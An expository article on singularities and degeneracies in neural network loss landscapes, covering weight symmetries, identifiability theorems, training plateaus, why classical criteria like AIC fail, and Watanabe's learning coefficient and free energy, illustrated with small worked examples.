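# Singularities and degeneracies in neural network loss landscapes

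## How weights can change while the loss stays the same

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a collection of examples, and the loss measures how badly they match. The loss landscape is like a terrain in which each point on the map is a setting of the weights and the height there is the loss. In neural networks, the lowest ground is usually a curve or a surface rather than a single point, so the weights can move along it, sometimes a long way, without changing the loss. Some of these movements don't change the network's output on any input. Others preserve its results on the training examples but change its outputs on inputs unlike them.

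Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so each point in it is one complete setting of the network's weights. The training distribution is the source of the training examples and determines which inputs occur, how often, and with what targets. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never produces. The minimum-loss set contains every weight setting that reaches the lowest loss. Degeneracy means that there are directions in weight space along which the loss stays constant or rises more slowly than the square of the distance moved.

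Most networks learn by some version of gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight, and each step moves the weights downhill from w to w − η∇L(w), where η is a small step size.

### A model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in training its two inputs are always equal, either both +1 or both −1. The target is their common value. The error is w₁ + w₂ − 1 when both inputs are +1 and the negative of that when both are −1, so the squared loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² in either case.

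Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly. On a sheet of paper with w₁ running to the right and w₂ running up, these settings form a straight line that slopes down at 45 degrees, through 1 on the vertical axis and 1 on the horizontal axis, and continues without end both ways. The landscape is a straight trough with this line as its floor. A step of length r off the line at a right angle raises the loss by 2r², and a step along it costs nothing. Four points on the floor:

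| Weights (w₁, w₂) | What the model computes | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | x₂ alone | 1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | the average of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| (5, −4) | five times x₁ minus four times x₂ | 1 | 9 |

The last column shows the problem. Each point on the line has the form (t, 1 − t), so the output is x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂). In the training data x₁ always equals x₂, so t has no effect on the output. On the new input (1, −1) the output is 2t − 1, so weights that fit the training data perfectly can produce any value, depending on t.

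Under gradient descent, the starting point determines t. Both entries of the gradient equal 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so each step changes both weights by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ stays constant. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (3, −6) ends at (5, −4). More training data of the same kind would not change either result.

The same problem arises in Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over weights instead of the single setting that gradient descent keeps. The prior is the distribution before any data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The posterior multiplies the prior at each setting by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples times the loss. Take a prior that draws each weight independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. As examples accumulate, the posterior narrows to a thin ridge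 on the line, but along the line it keeps the shape of the prior. The output on (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, and its posterior has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 after either ten examples or ten million. This prior makes the weights (5, −4) very improbable, since their output is more than six standard deviations from the mean. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) both remain plausible, and they give opposite outputs on (1, −1).

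The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is one of two matrices that detect the free direction. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) applies the usual second-order expansion to network training, in which a small weight change Δw changes the loss by about ∇L·Δw + ½ΔwᵀHΔw. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the Hessian term remains. In the example, all four entries of H equal 2, so the curvature is 4 in the direction (1, 1), across the trough, and 0 in the direction (1, −1), along it. Zero curvature does not always mean constant loss, though. For example, w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum but rises on both sides.

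The Fisher information matrix is computed from the model's predictions, so it needs no targets. For a model that defines a probability distribution p(z | w) over data z, *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) gives the matrix entry for weights j and k as the average of (∂ log p/∂wⱼ)(∂ log p/∂wₖ) over the model's own distribution. If the matrix maps a direction to zero, moving the weights in that direction does not change the predictions to leading order. If the two-weight model's output is the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, all four entries equal 1, and the matrix again maps the direction (1, −1) to zero. The average covers only training inputs. If the input (1, −1) is added to them, at any frequency above zero, the matrix becomes invertible. If that input also has a target, the line of solutions shrinks to a point.

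### Three ways for the loss to stay the same

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) classifies weight changes by what they preserve (the network's output or only its loss) and by the inputs over which they preserve it (all possible inputs, a given batch, or the average over one distribution). The distinction that matters for a network's behaviour is between function-preserving changes, which keep the output the same on every possible input, and loss-preserving changes, which keep only the loss on the training distribution the same. It helps to split function-preserving changes further by whether they do anything of interest inside the network.

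Many weight changes that preserve the loss only relabel or rescale parts of the network. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no net effect. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have similar symmetries. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its layers repeatedly read these vectors and add to them. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a query at one position and keys at the others, and the match between query and key determines how much information it moves. The match depends only on the product of the query and key weights, so multiplying one by c and the other by 1/c changes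 nothing. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a larger symmetry of this kind, in which the token vectors are rotated and the weights that read from and write to them are adjusted to compensate. Each block then performs the same computation in rotated coordinates.

Other changes preserve the network's function but alter its internal activity. Take a network that computes 2·ReLU(x), and add two neurons that both compute ReLU(x − 1), one with outgoing weight 3 and the other with −3. Their contributions to the output cancel for every x, but both neurons are active whenever x exceeds 1. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such changes can alter the internal representation of a network with one hidden layer. It describes the representation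 with a table that lists, for each pair of inputs, how similar the patterns of neuron activity are. Neuroscientists use such tables to compare brains with models. If a ReLU network has enough spare width, one can add the neurons of a quite different network, cancel their effect on the output, and scale up their activity until they dominate the table. Two networks that compute the same function can then have nearly uncorrelated tables, and two that compute different functions can have almost identical ones.

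These constructions do not establish that training produces networks of this kind. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares removes the cancelling neurons and leaves a single similarity table for each function. Ordinary rescaling also reweights the table, so the line between a relabelling and a real change in the internal computation is partly a matter of convenience. Researchers who look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, have to decide which differences to treat as real changes.

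Any change to the weights of the two-weight model changes its output on some input, so no change is function-preserving. Moving along its line preserves the loss only because the training inputs never separate x₁ from x₂. More generally, according to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, a change that preserves the average loss over one distribution may not preserve it over another. A loss-preserving change can even alter outputs on the training inputs. In one of the survey's examples, the loss depends only on how similar a linear network's outputs are to each other, so rotating all the outputs together changes every output but not the loss.

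In the same experiments that produced the similarity tables, Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starting points found six distinct solutions in two families, which solve the task with different functions. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that the same thing happens in large models, where large sets of low-loss weights include solutions that work in qualitatively different ways and generalise differently outside the training distribution. The XOR results cannot settle whether this is true of large models. Experiments that bear on that question began around 2019.

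### What a function-preserving change can still affect

A function-preserving change to the weights, by definition, leaves the model's output the same on every input, including unusual and adversarial ones, apart from possible tiny rounding differences on a real computer. Such a change therefore doesn't affect how the model will act in a new situation, as long as nobody modifies the weights afterwards.

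People often train models further, or compress them by pruning (deleting weights or components) or storing the numbers at lower precision. These operations act on the weights, so they can have different effects on two models that compute the same function. For example, a model that outputs a·b·x computes the same function with (a, b) = (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1). Suppose we train each version for one gradient step of size 0.01 on a new example with input 1 and target 2. The gradient of the loss (ab − 2)² is 2(ab − 2) times (b, a), so the balanced version moves to (1.02, 1.02) and outputs 1.04 on that input, while the lopsided version moves to about (10, 0.3) and outputs 3.00, overshooting the target. Deleting every weight smaller than 0.5 from the original versions would leave the balanced one unchanged but make the lopsided one output zero on every input.

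Trained language models show the same effect. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled the queries and keys of attention heads, checked that the predictions had not changed, and then ranked the heads by the size of their gradients, a common guide to which heads a model can do without. In the largest of fourteen pruning tests, two versions of one model with identical predictions lost 22 heads each, and the two lists of heads differed in only four places. Afterwards, one version scored 94.84% at classifying the sentiment of sentences and the other 50.92%, about chance. Kim also proves that suitable rescalings can put the heads in any order, provided their gradients are not zero. Kim chose the rescalings, so the test versions don't show how lopsided ordinary models are. The eight public models in the study need scale factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired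 weights. But rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings Kim tried.

Rescaling weights in ways that leave a model's output unchanged can also make the model easier to prune. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such rescalings in *Sparsity Induction for Accurate Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models*. They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as uncertain as it is under the model's predictions. The language model OPT-1.3B has a perplexity of 14.62. Deleting the half of its weights with the smallest absolute values raises this to 1712.82, which makes the model useless, but rescaling first keeps it to 26.39. The gain nearly vanishes with pruning rules that also take account of the data flowing through the network. Rescaling first improves perplexity from 18.40 to 18.27 with one such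 rule, Wanda, and slightly worsens it from 17.40 to 17.45 with another, SparseGPT. This is roughly what one should expect, because rescaling can freely change the absolute sizes of weights, which are all that the first pruning rule considers.

### Singular models and singular points

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, explained to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that classical statistics makes two assumptions about a model. The first is that different weights give different predictions. The second is that an infinitesimal change of weights always changes the predictions, which amounts to the Fisher information matrix being invertible. A model that breaks either assumption is called singular. The two-weight model breaks both on its training distribution. Neural networks in general also break both, and for a ReLU network the rescaling symmetry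 proves this without any data. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) makes the argument for networks with many layers.

A singular point is a narrower case, where the minimum-loss set itself stops being smooth, as at a crossing or a cusp. The two-weight model has no singular points because its minimum-loss set is a straight line, which is smooth everywhere. Replacing the two weights with their sum would remove the degeneracy altogether.

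The loss a²b² arises when a model outputs a·b·x, the inputs are +1 or −1, and the target is always zero. The loss is zero when a = 0 or b = 0, so the minimum-loss set is the two axes, which cross at the origin. At (3, 0), changing a leaves the loss at zero, but moving b away from zero raises it by 9b². At the origin, either weight can change by any amount without raising the loss if the other stays at zero, but moving both by r raises it by r⁴. Every entry of the Hessian at the origin is zero. No smooth change of coordinates turns a crossing into a line, so merging the two weights into one fails here. Filan said that one can change the weights one way or another way but not both at once. Murfet replied that "symmetry" is not a sufficient word for this and that "degeneracy" is better. Sumio Watanabe's theory covers how to do statistics near such points and measures degeneracy with a number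 called the learning coefficient.

For behaviour on new inputs, the smooth line is the more dangerous of the two shapes here, because points along it give different answers. Every point on the two axes, including the crossing, makes a·b·x equal to zero for every x, so they all compute the same function. The crossing does affect further training, however. Suppose the target changes from 0 to the input x itself, so that the loss becomes (ab − 1)². The gradient at (3, 0) is then (0, −6), so gradient descent immediately changes b. At the origin the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that starts there cannot leave.

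The literature does not distinguish between these terms. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* warns that some authors use "singularity" for a non-invertible Hessian and others for degenerate derivatives of the network's outputs. *Dead Directions* (2026) uses "singular set" for all the weights that fit exactly, which would include every point of the smooth line.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that if a network's outputs depend smoothly on its weights, then for any fixed training inputs and almost every choice of targets, the set of weights with zero loss has no singular points. The a²b² example is one of the exceptions. If the target changes so that the loss becomes (ab − c)² for some nonzero c, the two crossing lines become the two smooth branches of a hyperbola. The exception matters because c = 0 is the case in which the task needs less than the model's full capacity,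 and overparameterised networks may often be near that situation. A small nonzero c also changes little in practice. With c = 0.0001, the minimum-loss set is technically smooth, but the loss at the origin is only 0.00000001, so any training run or measurement too coarse to register that difference will behave as if the two lines still crossed.

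## The 1990s: Different weights that compute the same function

Could someone who can run a neural network on any input and read its exact output, but can't look inside, work out its weights? In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) ask whether the function a network computes determines its architecture, weights and biases (the constants that neurons add to their inputs). It can't determine them completely, because swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the function. The question is therefore how much ambiguity remains beyond such obvious cases.

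Robert Hecht-Nielsen began the search for these ambiguities in 1990. Much of the early work concerned networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. With a single input x and h neurons, such a network computes

f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h·tanh(b_h·x + c_h).

Each neuron has an incoming weight b, a bias c and an outgoing weight a. The network sums the neurons' contributions, so any two neurons can trade places without changing the function. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a, b and c for one neuron also leaves the function unchanged. With h neurons, there are h! orders and 2ʰ choices of sign, so a network with ten distinct neurons has 3,715,891,200 equivalent settings. In *On the geometry of feedforward neural network weight spaces* (1991), Chen and Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that the loss landscape must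 therefore contain many copies of any global minimum. Two years later, in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen derived smaller regions of weight space that a search can cover without missing any function.

### When the function determines the weights

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that most one-hidden-layer tanh networks have no other ambiguities. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) restates the theorem. A network is reducible if some neuron has a = 0 or b = 0, or if two neurons have the same pair (b, c) or opposite pairs. Otherwise it is irreducible. Two irreducible networks compute the same function if and only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other. Sussmann also showed that a network is reducible exactly when a network with fewer neurons could compute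 the same function.

This follows from the linear independence of tanh curves. If no two curves tanh(bx + c) have the same or opposite (b, c), and none is flat, then a weighted sum of them plus a constant is zero for every x only if all the weights and the constant are zero. Subtracting one irreducible network from another that computes the same function gives a sum of tanh curves plus a constant that equals zero everywhere. Each neuron in one network must therefore cancel against a neuron in the other, which is possible only if their incoming weights and biases agree up to sign.

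Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution give an irreducible network with probability 1, because exact zeros and coincidences have probability zero. But the theorem assumes the two networks agree on every input, not just on a training set.

Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the result to tanh networks with many layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993). Their proof also requires that every bias is nonzero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that the ratios of certain weights are not simple fractions. Almost all networks meet these conditions, though Fefferman and Markel did not think the conditions were the weakest possible.

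The rescaling of ReLU neurons works for any positive factor, provided any bias is rescaled too, so the equivalent settings form a curve instead of separate points. Ziyin (2024) notes in *How can physics help understand deep learning?* that this symmetry makes gradient descent with very small steps conserve a quantity. In a model that outputs u·w·x, for example, u² − w² stays constant during training, so the starting point determines which of the equivalent solutions training reaches.

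Some ReLU networks have further ambiguities, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick call hidden symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. For example, suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so this neuron outputs zero on every input, and small changes to its incoming weights don't change the network's function. Such settings fill a volume of weight space, so random weights have a real chance of being among them. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, Grigsby's group found in experiments that networks without hidden symmetries become more common as width increases and less common as depth increases.

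Zhao and colleagues also report a partial answer for transformers, from a 2025 proof about attention layers without the softmax (the step that turns match scores into proportions). Only three kinds of rescaling leave the function of such layers unchanged: moving an invertible matrix between a layer's query and key weights, moving one between its value weights and the next layer's weights, and moving a constant factor between the query-key product and the value weights. Numerical checks suggest that restoring the softmax rules out only the constant-factor rescaling, but this remains a conjecture.

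### Networks with spare neurons

Reducible networks have much more freedom than swaps and sign flips. In the one-hidden-layer tanh network, the possibilities are:

| Redundancy | What can change without changing the function |
|---|---|
| A neuron with zero outgoing weight (a = 0) | Its b and c, freely |
| A neuron with zero incoming weight (b = 0) | Its a and c and the output bias d, if d + a·tanh(c) stays the same |
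| Two neurons with the same b and c | Their outgoing weights, if the sum stays the same |
| Two neurons with opposite b and c | Their outgoing weights, if the difference stays the same |

The smallest example is a single neuron that computes a·tanh(bx), where b determines what the neuron detects. When b is small, the output is roughly proportional to x over a wide range, and when b is large, it depends on little more than the sign of x. Suppose the training inputs are +1 and −1 and the target is always zero. The loss is a²·tanh²(b), which is zero when a = 0 or b = 0, so the minimum-loss set is again two crossing lines. On the line a = 0, the network outputs zero for every x regardless of b, so b cannot be determined from the network's outputs.

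Now change the target to x itself. The loss becomes (a·tanh(b) − 1)². At a = 0 its slope is −2·tanh(b) with respect to a and zero with respect to b. One gradient step of size 0.1 therefore leaves b alone and moves a to 0.2·tanh(b). Four networks that computed the same function before the step now look like this:

| b | New value of a | Output on the training input 1 | Output on the new input 0.1 |
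|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.186 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.193 |

The network with b = 0 cannot learn, and the one with b = 0.1 has barely started. The last two networks have made about the same progress on the training input, but their outputs for the input 0.1 differ by a factor of five.

Spare neurons also connect settings that would otherwise be separate. For example, a network might compute 2·tanh(3x) with its first neuron and have a blank second neuron, so that (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (2, 3, 0, 0). Raising b₂ to 3 doesn't change the function because a₂ is zero. Lowering a₁ to 0 while raising a₂ to 2 then preserves the function as long as their sum stays at 2. Finally, lowering b₁ to 0 has no effect because a₁ is now zero, and it completes the swap of the two neurons' weights. Similar moves with a blank neuron can swap any two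 neurons or flip the signs of any neuron's weights. Farrugia-Roberts uses them to prove that a path of straight segments connects any two reducible settings that compute the same function. If at least half of the neurons are redundant, seven segments are enough. Adding one blank neuron to an irreducible ten-neuron network therefore joins its 3.7 billion copies into one connected set. The function stays the same along these paths, but it can change along the low-loss paths that researchers later found between deep networks.

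Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible tanh networks matter even though random weights almost never produce one. Training does not pick weights at random and may favour such simple solutions, and a network close to a reducible one has nearly the same freedom. Ziyin gives one reason to expect training to favour reducible networks when it penalises large weights. For example, flipping the sign of w does not change the loss (w² − 1)² + γw². When γ is below 2, this loss has one positive and one negative minimum, but when γ is 2 or more, its only minimum is w = 0. In general, a strong enough penalty forces every global minimum to be unchanged by the symmetry. If the symmetry swaps two neurons, they must then be identical. Ziyin's result does not establish that the penalties used in practice are strong enough, and Farrugia-Roberts left open the empirical question of how often ordinary training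 ends near a reducible network.

### Splitting a neuron in two

Duplicate neurons matter during training even if the final network has none. Fukumizu and Amari showed why in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999). They started with a smaller network that is at a minimum of its own loss but has too few neurons to fit the data perfectly. They then replaced one neuron, with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, with two copies. Both copies have incoming weight u, and their outgoing weights are t·v and (1 − t)·v. These add up to v for any t, including values below 0 or above 1, so the larger network always computes the same function as the smaller one. As t varies, the larger network's weights trace out a straight line.

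The gradient is zero at every point on this line. The derivative of the loss with respect to either outgoing weight equals its derivative with respect to v in the smaller network, which is zero because the smaller network is at a minimum. The derivative with respect to the incoming weight of a copy is t or 1 − t times the derivative with respect to u, which is also zero. So gradient descent without noise that starts exactly on the line stays there.

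The larger network can do better only by making the two copies different. Move their incoming weights to u + (1 − t)δ and u − tδ, which keeps the average of the two, weighted by their outgoing weights, at u. To second order, the loss changes by

½·t(1 − t)·A·δ².

A is the sum over the training examples of ℓ′·v·φ″(ux)·x², where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on that example and φ″ is the second derivative of the neuron's activation function. A depends on the smaller network and the data but not on t.

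The factor t(1 − t) is positive when t is between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. If A is positive, separating the copies raises the loss at t = 0.5 but lowers it at t = 2. The segment between 0 and 1 then consists of local minima, and the rest of the line consists of saddles, points from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. If A is negative, the segment consists of saddles and the rest of the line consists of local minima. All these points compute the same function and so have the same loss, but a small step can lower the loss only from the saddles.

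With several inputs, A becomes a matrix, and if it has both positive and negative eigenvalues, the whole line consists of saddles. If the smaller network fits the data perfectly, every ℓ′ is zero and so is A, and the line is part of the minimum-loss set. The proof that local minima exist also requires the network to have a single output. Fukumizu and Amari found that with more outputs, the line consists of saddles, but they did not know whether local minima of another kind exist.

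They checked the result on a target that two neurons could match almost exactly. The best network with one neuron had an outgoing weight of 0.984, and A was 1.910. They split the neuron evenly into two and computed the loss at a million random points nearby in weight space. All of these points had a higher loss than the split network, although a much better solution existed farther away.

### Plateaus

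Training often has plateaus, long periods in which the loss hardly falls before it suddenly drops. Fukumizu and Amari explain how a split neuron can cause one. The segment of local minima attracts nearby weights but doesn't fix their position along it. When training uses one example at a time, each step is slightly random, so t drifts. Once t leaves the segment, a downhill direction appears and the two copies move apart. Until then, it is almost impossible to tell from the loss how close the network is to escaping.

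In a simulation, Fukumizu and Amari started a network with three tanh neurons near such a segment. The loss stayed almost flat for about 50,000 passes through the data and then fell steeply. This shows that such a segment can cause a plateau, but they had chosen the starting point, and A had eigenvalues of both signs for many training sets, which rules out an attracting segment. They left open whether plateaus also have other causes.

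A neuron with a small outgoing weight can also slow training. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) includes a model with a single neuron, which has an outgoing weight ξ and an angle θ that sets which combination of two inputs it detects. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is proportional to ξ, so θ barely changes when ξ is close to zero. If the neuron points the wrong way, training first shrinks ξ, because the neuron's output increases the error, and θ then improves only slowly. In the paper's simulations, the true network had ξ = 1, far from the singularity, but many runs still passed close to ξ = 0 and slowed down there. A larger step size does not reliably fix plateaus, because weights that jump away from a singular region may fall back into it.

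Amari had proposed a remedy in 1998, the natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. In this model the matrix entry for θ is proportional to ξ², so the speed of θ becomes proportional to 1/ξ instead of ξ. The neuron therefore turns quickly near the singularity, and the plateaus disappeared from the simulations. However, inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation, and computing it exactly requires knowing the distribution of inputs.

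When a network has more neurons than the task needs, the singularity can also be the correct solution. Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari analyse training in this case in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*. Earlier work that Amari and colleagues review found that two-neuron networks tend towards a point on the line of duplicates where one of the two outgoing weights is zero. All the points on the line give the same function, but at this one a user could delete the neuron with the zero weight without adjusting anything else.

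### Why classical statistics failed

Choosing the number of neurons in a network is a standard statistical problem. A larger network can always fit the training data at least as well, but it also fits more of the noise. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by adding 2k/n to twice the average training error, where k is the number of weights, n is the number of examples and the error is the negative log-likelihood. The user picks the network with the lowest total. Amari and colleagues report that Hagiwara, Toda and Usui used AIC to choose network sizes in 1993, found that it worked badly, and were the first to trace the problem to singularities.

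The penalty relies on a normal approximation. In a model without degeneracy, the best-fitting weights are approximately normally distributed around the true ones, with a covariance matrix equal to 1/n times the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so fitting k weights to noise raises twice the log-likelihood by k on average. If the data are pure noise and the model is a·tanh(bx + c), the true a is zero, and b and c have no true values for estimates to scatter around. The Fisher information matrix then has zeros in the rows for b and c, so it has no inverse.

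AIC's penalty is also too small. If b and c are fixed in advance, fitting a to the noise raises twice the log-likelihood by 1 on average. But training also fits b and c, so it finds the curve that best fits the noise. AIC accepts the neuron if the gain exceeds 6, which is 2 for each of its three weights. In a model without degeneracy, three useless weights would pass this test about 11% of the time. If the available curves are equivalent to 100 independent attempts to fit the noise, the useless neuron passes about 76% of the time, and with 1,000 attempts it nearly always passes. Kenji Fukumizu showed in 2003 that in multilayer networks, under certain conditions, the gain grows with the logarithm of n instead of levelling off.

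Deciding whether a network needs another neuron means deciding whether a smaller network could compute the true function. If it could, the larger network computes that function only at reducible weight settings, so the approximation fails in exactly the cases that AIC is supposed to decide. Two other common criteria, BIC and MDL, rely on the same bell curve. *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression* (Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues, 2001) describes the same objection to the network information criterion, a version of AIC for neural networks.

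Bayesian inference behaves differently because it averages over weights instead of choosing the best ones. Amari and colleagues observe that a smooth prior over weights strongly favours functions that need fewer neurons, because whole lines and surfaces of weights compute each of these functions. To calculate how strong this preference is, we need to measure these sets of weights near the points where they cross. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to provide a way to do this.

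## From 1999: Watanabe's theory of learning in degenerate models

In 1999 Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, began publishing a theory of Bayesian inference that works even when the Fisher information matrix has no inverse. Classical formulas measure a model's size by its number of weights. Watanabe's formulas replace that count with the learning coefficient λ, which depends on the shape of the loss near its minimum and therefore on the data as well as the model. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) reviews the main results.

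### Degeneracy as a volume

Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume V(ε) of this set shrinks too, and for small ε it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is usually 1. A low λ means that many nearly optimal weights remain even when the tolerance is strict. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, also interpret λ as a number of bits. When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying where the good weights are takes λ more bits. With λ = 10, each halving leaves 1/1,024 of the volume.

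Four losses, with the volume measured inside a bounded region:

| Loss | Weights within ε of the minimum | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of radius √ε, with area πε | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² | A strip of width √(2ε) along the line | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | An interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| a²b² | A cross with tapering arms, with area 2√ε·(2 + ln 1/ε) in the square from −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

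The first loss is an ordinary bowl. In a bowl with d weights, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose d axes are all proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. This is the value for every regular model, meaning one with a single best setting and positive curvature in every direction. The second loss, from the two-weight model, has one free direction, so it behaves like the loss of a model with one weight. The third has no free direction, but its single weight contributes half as much to λ as usual because the loss rises so slowly.

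Applying the same law to a small ball around one solution gives that solution's local learning coefficient (LLC). The λ of the whole model is the smallest LLC on the minimum-loss set. For a²b², the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the two axes, and the point where they cross differs only in having the extra logarithm.

At a sharper singular point, λ itself can be lower. The loss (a² − b³)² is zero on a curve with two branches that meet in a cusp at the origin. Everywhere else the curve is smooth and the loss rises quadratically away from it, so λ is 1/2. Dividing a by 8 and b by 4 divides areas by 32 and the loss by 4,096. So when the tolerance becomes 4,096 times stricter, the low-loss area around the cusp shrinks by a factor of 32, while a low-loss strip along the smooth part shrinks by a factor of 64. Since 32 is 4,096 to the power 5/12, the cusp has λ = 5/12. With a strict enough tolerance, nearly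 all the low-loss weights lie near the cusp.

### Resolution of singularities

That trick relied on a special scaling. The general method uses resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Resolution replaces the singular point with a curve or surface of new points, separating the branches that met there. In the new coordinates u, the excess loss is a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …. The change of coordinates also rescales volumes by a factor that behaves like another product, u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) · …. Each coordinate that appears in the loss gives a number (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these numbers is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for it in one patch of the new space.

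For the cusp, the single substitution a = s³u and b = s² is enough where b is positive. The loss becomes s¹²(u² − 1)², and the area factor is 2s⁴. The two branches become the separate lines u = 1 and u = −1, and the line s = 0 corresponds to the cusp point. The coordinate s gives (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12. Near either branch the loss vanishes like an ordinary square, which gives 1/2. The side where b is negative also gives 5/12, so λ, the smallest of these values, is 5/12.

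The loss a²b² is already a product. Both coordinates give 1/2, and m is 2 because they tie. For the bowl, substituting w₁ = r and w₂ = ru turns the loss into r²(1 + u²) with an area factor of r, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. With d weights the factor is r^(d−1), and the rule gives d/2 again.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged. Such a change can multiply volumes by a bounded factor, which affects c but not the exponent. Therefore λ is insensitive to the rescalings that changed Kim's pruning rankings, and it cannot be used to detect their effects on pruning or further training.

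### Free energy

The main use of λ is in the free energy, a standard score for comparing Bayesian models. With L_n(w) for the average loss on n examples and φ(w) for the prior, it is

F_n = −ln ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the integral is the probability of the data under the model, so a lower free energy is better. The volume law gives its approximate size. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, and weights within about 1/n of the minimum all contribute about equally. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n·L_n(w₀)) times V(1/n), where w₀ is an optimal setting. Taking logarithms gives

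F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n + terms that stay bounded.

This shortcut ignores the random difference between the loss on n examples and the expected loss. That difference is hard to control near a singular point. Watanabe shows that, in the resolved coordinates, the difference converges to a well-behaved random function and affects only the bounded terms.

In a regular model the second term is (d/2)·ln n, the penalty in BIC, which is one of the criteria that failed for neural networks. The corrected penalty requires λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) avoids this problem by using an average over sampled weights that has the same leading terms as the free energy. Later methods for estimating λ in trained networks build on this approach.

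### Internal model selection

Suppose the posterior has two regions to choose between, one around a simple solution with λ = 10 and one around a complex solution with λ = 30. The simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01. Each region has its own free energy, and the posterior odds between them are the exponential of the difference. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues derive the resulting rule. Ignoring the lower-order terms, the simple region's free energy minus the complex region's is

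0.01·n − 20·ln n.

With 1,000 examples this is 10 − 138 = −128, so the posterior concentrates almost entirely on the simple solution despite its higher loss. With 10,000 examples the difference is −84. It reaches zero when n/ln n = 2,000, at about 19,800 examples, and beyond that the posterior favours the complex solution. The odds switch abruptly, going from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it within about 1,000 examples.

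This is internal model selection. The posterior favors regions of a single network's weight space based on the same tradeoff between accuracy and size that the classical criteria use to compare separate models.

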